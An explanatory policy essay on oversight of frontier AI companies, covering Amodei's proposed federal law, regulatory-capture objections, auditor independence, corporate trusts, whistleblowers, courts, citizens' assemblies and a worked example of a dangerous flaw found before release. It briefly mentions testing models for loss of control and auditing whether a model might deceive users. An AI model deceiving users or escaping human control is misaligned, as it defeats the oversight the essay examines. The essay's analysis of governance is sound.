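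Supporters of handing decisions to AI argue that once it makes better decisions than people, some people will die unnecessarily if we refuse to use it. They give the example of self-driving cars, which people should prefer if the cars crash less often than human drivers do. Some imagine that people could freely choose an AI government. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) describes an essay by Scott Alexander that includes "President Claude", an AI that wins an election, and a parliament in which each person's AI representative votes as that person would after studying the issue for thousands of hours.

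Making better decisions doesn't give anyone the right to rule, though. If it did, a wise dictator would have a better claim to power than a mediocre elected government. An election could give an AI president the right to rule for one term, but voters would also need to be able to remove it. Removing it would be difficult if the police, the army and the people counting the votes all relied on the same AI.

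Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is useful, but it becomes less clear as the tasks add up. Suppose an official lets a model decide 10,000 benefit claims a day and checks ten of them. She can formally reverse any decision, but in practice the model decides who gets money. People still govern if they can spot bad decisions, reverse them in time and run the office without the model. An official who has dismissed all the claims staff probably can no longer run the office without it.

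None of the named executives said that AI should govern people, so they mainly disagree about how to prevent it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman propose limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing the next threshold. Mowshowitz thinks AI companies know that handing control to AI is unpopular but have no workable alternative. The only good alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligence. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes someone building AI at a large company who said that rule by AI was not his "preferred outcome", but that he saw no other option once superintelligence existed. If many of his colleagues think this way, someone outside the company will need to enforce promises to keep people in control.

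### Arrangements that depend less on one person

A good arrangement should produce a tolerable decision even if the person in charge is careless, frightened or dishonest. That requires someone else who can say no and who learns enough in time to know when to say it.

| Arrangement | Who can say no | To whom | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory review before release | A regulator | A company that wants to release a model | Tests and the company's risk assessment |
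| Independent audit | The auditor, if the law makes its approval a condition | The company | Models, records and interviews with staff |
| Licensing | A regulator | A company that wants to train frontier models at all | Its security, staff and safety record |
| Antitrust law | Courts, often after competition agencies or customers sue | Companies that merge, collude or shut out competitors | Contracts, prices and internal messages |
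| Corporate trust or safety committee | Trustees or directors | The chief executive and investors | Mostly what managers tell them |
| Whistleblower protection | Nobody directly, but an employee can alert someone who can | The company | First-hand knowledge and internal documents |
| Judicial review | Judges | Officials | The official's reasons and both sides' arguments |
| Citizens' assembly | Nobody, unless politicians agree to follow its advice | Legislators | Briefings from experts who disagree |
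| Joint public–private project | The government and the company, if both must consent | Each other | Shared access to the model and its tests |

### What Amodei wants Congress to pass

Amodei published the most detailed recent proposal from an AI executive on 30 November. He wants laws based on five principles:

- A company would assess the risks each time it starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
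- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, and also training or internal use.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with roughly the same access as employees.
- A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
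- The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

Parekh explains that the last principle would use capability thresholds, so that a company couldn't train or deploy a stronger model without matching improvements in safety and security. The rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum, so states could still pass stricter laws.

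The EU's AI Act generally exempts testing before release, a gap that the Hugging Face attack revealed. The power to block training and internal use would avoid this gap. Amodei also wants blocking decisions to follow a "well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Anthropic had asked for something similar when the government withdrew Fable 5.

The proposal has little chance of becoming law soon without Trump's support. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that the administration would veto any such law. Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, but that would require many Republican votes. Parthasarathy thinks some Republicans may now be willing to work with Democrats on AI safety.

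### Is the proposal regulatory capture?

David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that audits and tests are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but wouldn't work for the many small, customised models that businesses use.

If the law covers only frontier companies, a small start-up would pay nothing. But the costs would begin just as it became a serious competitor to Anthropic, so Sacks's objection still partly applies. The government could reduce the problem by paying for a new company's first assessments. Safety advocates, by contrast, worry that exempting small models would leave dangerous ones without safeguards.

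Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* that Sacks had earlier argued that companies don't need the government's permission to slow down. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that he is right about short pauses. Amodei answers that one company that refuses to be careful can put the public at risk, even if others slow down.

Critics on the left also distrust the industry's role. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf argued in September that Amodei's earlier proposals all benefited Anthropic, partly because they would require competitors to adopt practices Anthropic already had. Karpf cites Lina Khan, the former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the commission could already do much more to hold AI companies responsible for harm. *Dario Amodei Again Urges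 Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), in the conservative *National Review*, reports that Amodei's new proposals met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

Some of the plan would clearly cost Anthropic money. For example, a legal waiting period would hold back its research for 60 days, compared with 14 days under its voluntary one. The delay would hurt Anthropic most if it were ahead, since its competitors could use the time to catch up.

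Other parts of Amodei's plan are more convenient for Anthropic. He wants stronger export controls on chips, blocks on Chinese companies' remote access to data centres, and a crackdown on *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. He argues that the United States can safely slow down only if China can't catch up. But these measures would also weaken the developers of cheap models that compete with Claude, so Congress should seek evidence about the measures from people who don't sell AI.

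A proposal can benefit its author and still be right. Legislators can reduce the risk of regulatory capture by having independent experts set the thresholds and by publishing every company's comments on the draft. The critics' distrust of Anthropic is a reason to pass a binding law, because Anthropic can change its voluntary policies whenever it likes. According to Parekh, Amodei describes the company's recent steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

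### Regulators and auditors

A regulator that reviews each model can look for specific dangers, while a licence depends more on whether the company is competent. A licensing authority could, for example, refuse to let a company train a frontier model until it has safeguards against theft of the weights. Model reviews and licences work well together, since good tests don't help much if someone steals the model before testing is finished.

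Both can fail if the regulator relies too heavily on the company. America's aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX, partly because they had the expertise. Two of the aircraft then crashed, killing 346 people. A regulator may also not dare to suspend a company's license if its model runs hospitals and banks.

Independent auditors could supply some of the missing expertise. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want compulsory AI audits. Massachusetts could become the first state to require independent testing for catastrophic risks. Its Senate has passed such a provision, but the House version of the bill doesn't include it. The two chambers have until 5 January 2027 to agree (Mendelsohn, *Massachusetts might become the first US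 state to require independent AI evals*, 2026).

Karpf doubts that evaluators inside a company would stay independent. If they earn a fifth of what the company's employees earn, many will eventually apply to work there. If the company pays them well, they have a reason to please it. He compares this to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which approved the accounts of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Banks do have government supervisors working alongside their staff, but the banks can't remove them.

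An experiment in India suggests how to fix this. Factories in Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tested a different system on a randomly chosen group of factories. Each got a randomly assigned auditor paid from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. Auditors in this system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories polluted less.

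Measuring smoke is much easier than measuring whether an AI model might deceive its users, so AI audits may not improve as much. But governments could copy the method cheaply by charging AI companies a fee and assigning auditors themselves. The White House accord instead lets each company hire its own auditors.

### Boards, employees and competitors

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust so that people with no financial stake in the company could restrain its leaders. Under the plan the company described in 2023, the trustees would gradually gain the power to appoint a majority of the board. Those directors could dismiss a chief executive who insisted on a reckless release.

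The design has weak points. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. The trustees appoint directors but don't approve models, so they may learn about a problem long after a model's release. Formal authority may also not be enough. OpenAI's directors removed Altman, but the company's employees and investors made them take him back.

OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a release. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and one of the Anthropic trust's first trustees, joined the committee in September. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) says that neither OpenAI nor the industry in general is on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A director who says this publicly is probably less likely than most to approve whatever managers want. But this restraint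 again depends on the character of the individuals on the committee. Christiano thinks outsiders should judge AI companies by behaviour and results that they can verify.

Employees often know about a danger before any director does. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose valuable shares if they criticised the company. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. California's SB 53 now protects employees who report serious dangers, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere. Whistleblowers still face risks, because AI safety is a small field and they may need another job in it. A report also does little good if the official who receives it has no power to act.

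Antitrust law also helps, by preserving alternatives to any one company. But competition pressures companies to cut corners, and antitrust law can stop them from agreeing not to do so. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a planned agreement. Customers can still sue, as subscribers did in September, so a lasting agreement to slow down would probably require a new law.

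### Judges, citizens and joint projects

Judges can make officials give reasons, which matters most when an official wants to punish a critic. They are less useful for deciding whether a model is safe. In the Pentagon dispute, two courts reached different conclusions about largely the same events, and judges would have even more trouble with secret tests of a model's hacking ability. They can still check whether the official had evidence, followed the law and treated similar companies alike.

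Citizens' assemblies are better suited to questions about values. Ireland brought together 99 randomly chosen citizens and a judge to discuss subjects including abortion. They recommended legalising it, and 66% of voters backed removing the constitutional ban in a 2018 referendum. A similar assembly could consider how much risk from AI is acceptable, or whether the police should use AI to monitor public places. It couldn't respond quickly to a newly discovered flaw. Politicians can also ignore its advice. Macron promised to pass on a French climate assembly's proposals "without filter", but the government later weakened or dropped many of them.

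A joint project would combine a company's expertise with the government's authority. Each side could hold a veto, so training a more powerful model would need the consent of both. Officials would see problems as they arose instead of depending on the company's reports.

The partners in a joint project might both approve a dangerous model, the president because he wants a military advantage and the company because it wants government money. If the project absorbed every leading developer, no independent company could refuse an improper order or find a flaw in the project's work. A joint project would need outside auditors and a legislature with real power over its budget, and it would be safer if it had competitors.

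### A dangerous flaw a week before release

Suppose a company plans to release a model next Monday. Today an engineer finds that a series of harmless-looking questions makes the model write software that could shut down water treatment plants. A fix will take a month, and the delay will cost the company $300 million.

If the company releases the model anyway, there is a 5% chance of an attack that does $10 billion of damage, so the expected damage is $500 million. The company expects to bear a tenth of this, or $50 million, through lawsuits and lost customers.

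**Self-regulation.** The chief executive has the last word, and she relies on the engineer's report. If she cares only about profit, she releases the model, because $50 million is less than $300 million. She delays only if she gives other people's losses more than about 56% of the weight she gives her own. Self-regulation therefore depends on her being conscientious enough and on her seeing the report, which a manager worried about the deadline might never show her. OpenAI and Anthropic have both delayed models voluntarily. The safety committee could also stop the release, but only if it hears about the flaw.

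**Presidential discretion.** The president can stop the release, but no law requires the company to tell him about the flaw, and a chief executive who expects him to overreact has a strong reason not to. He might still hear of it from an investor or a competitor, as officials did with Fable 5. He could then order a halt within hours, probably faster than any regulator could. He could also let the release go ahead because the chief executive supports him, or ban all the company's models because she doesn't. He doesn't have to publish his reasons, so outsiders couldn't easily tell a good decision from a corrupt one.

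Under a **statutory regulator**, the law requires the company to report the flaw within 72 hours. The regulator can then delay the release for two weeks while an auditor repeats the engineer's test. It can extend the delay if it gives written reasons, which the company can challenge in court.

A profit-seeking executive might still hide the flaw if reporting it would cost $300 million. If the fine for hiding it is also $300 million and she has a 50% chance of getting caught, hiding it costs her an average of $200 million, including lawsuits and lost customers. She would report it only if the chance of getting caught were above five in six. At a 50% chance, a $600 million fine would change her mind, but California's maximum of $1 million would make almost no difference. Protected whistleblowers and independent auditors also help because they make her more likely to get caught.

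The regulator can fail too. If a release goes ahead automatically when the two weeks run out, an understaffed agency may miss the deadline. If every release needs its approval, it may delay useful models too long, because people are more likely to blame it for a disaster it allowed than for a medical discovery it held up. The regulator may also have no authority over copies the company's own staff already use, unless the law covers internal use, as Amodei proposes.

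The president may control the regulator as well. In March 2025 Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the FTC, although a 1914 law lets a president remove commissioners only for reasons such as neglect of duty. A regulator who expects to be dismissed for blocking a favoured company may decide not to. Publishing the reasons and test results would at least make that decision harder to hide and give Congress or a court evidence to examine.
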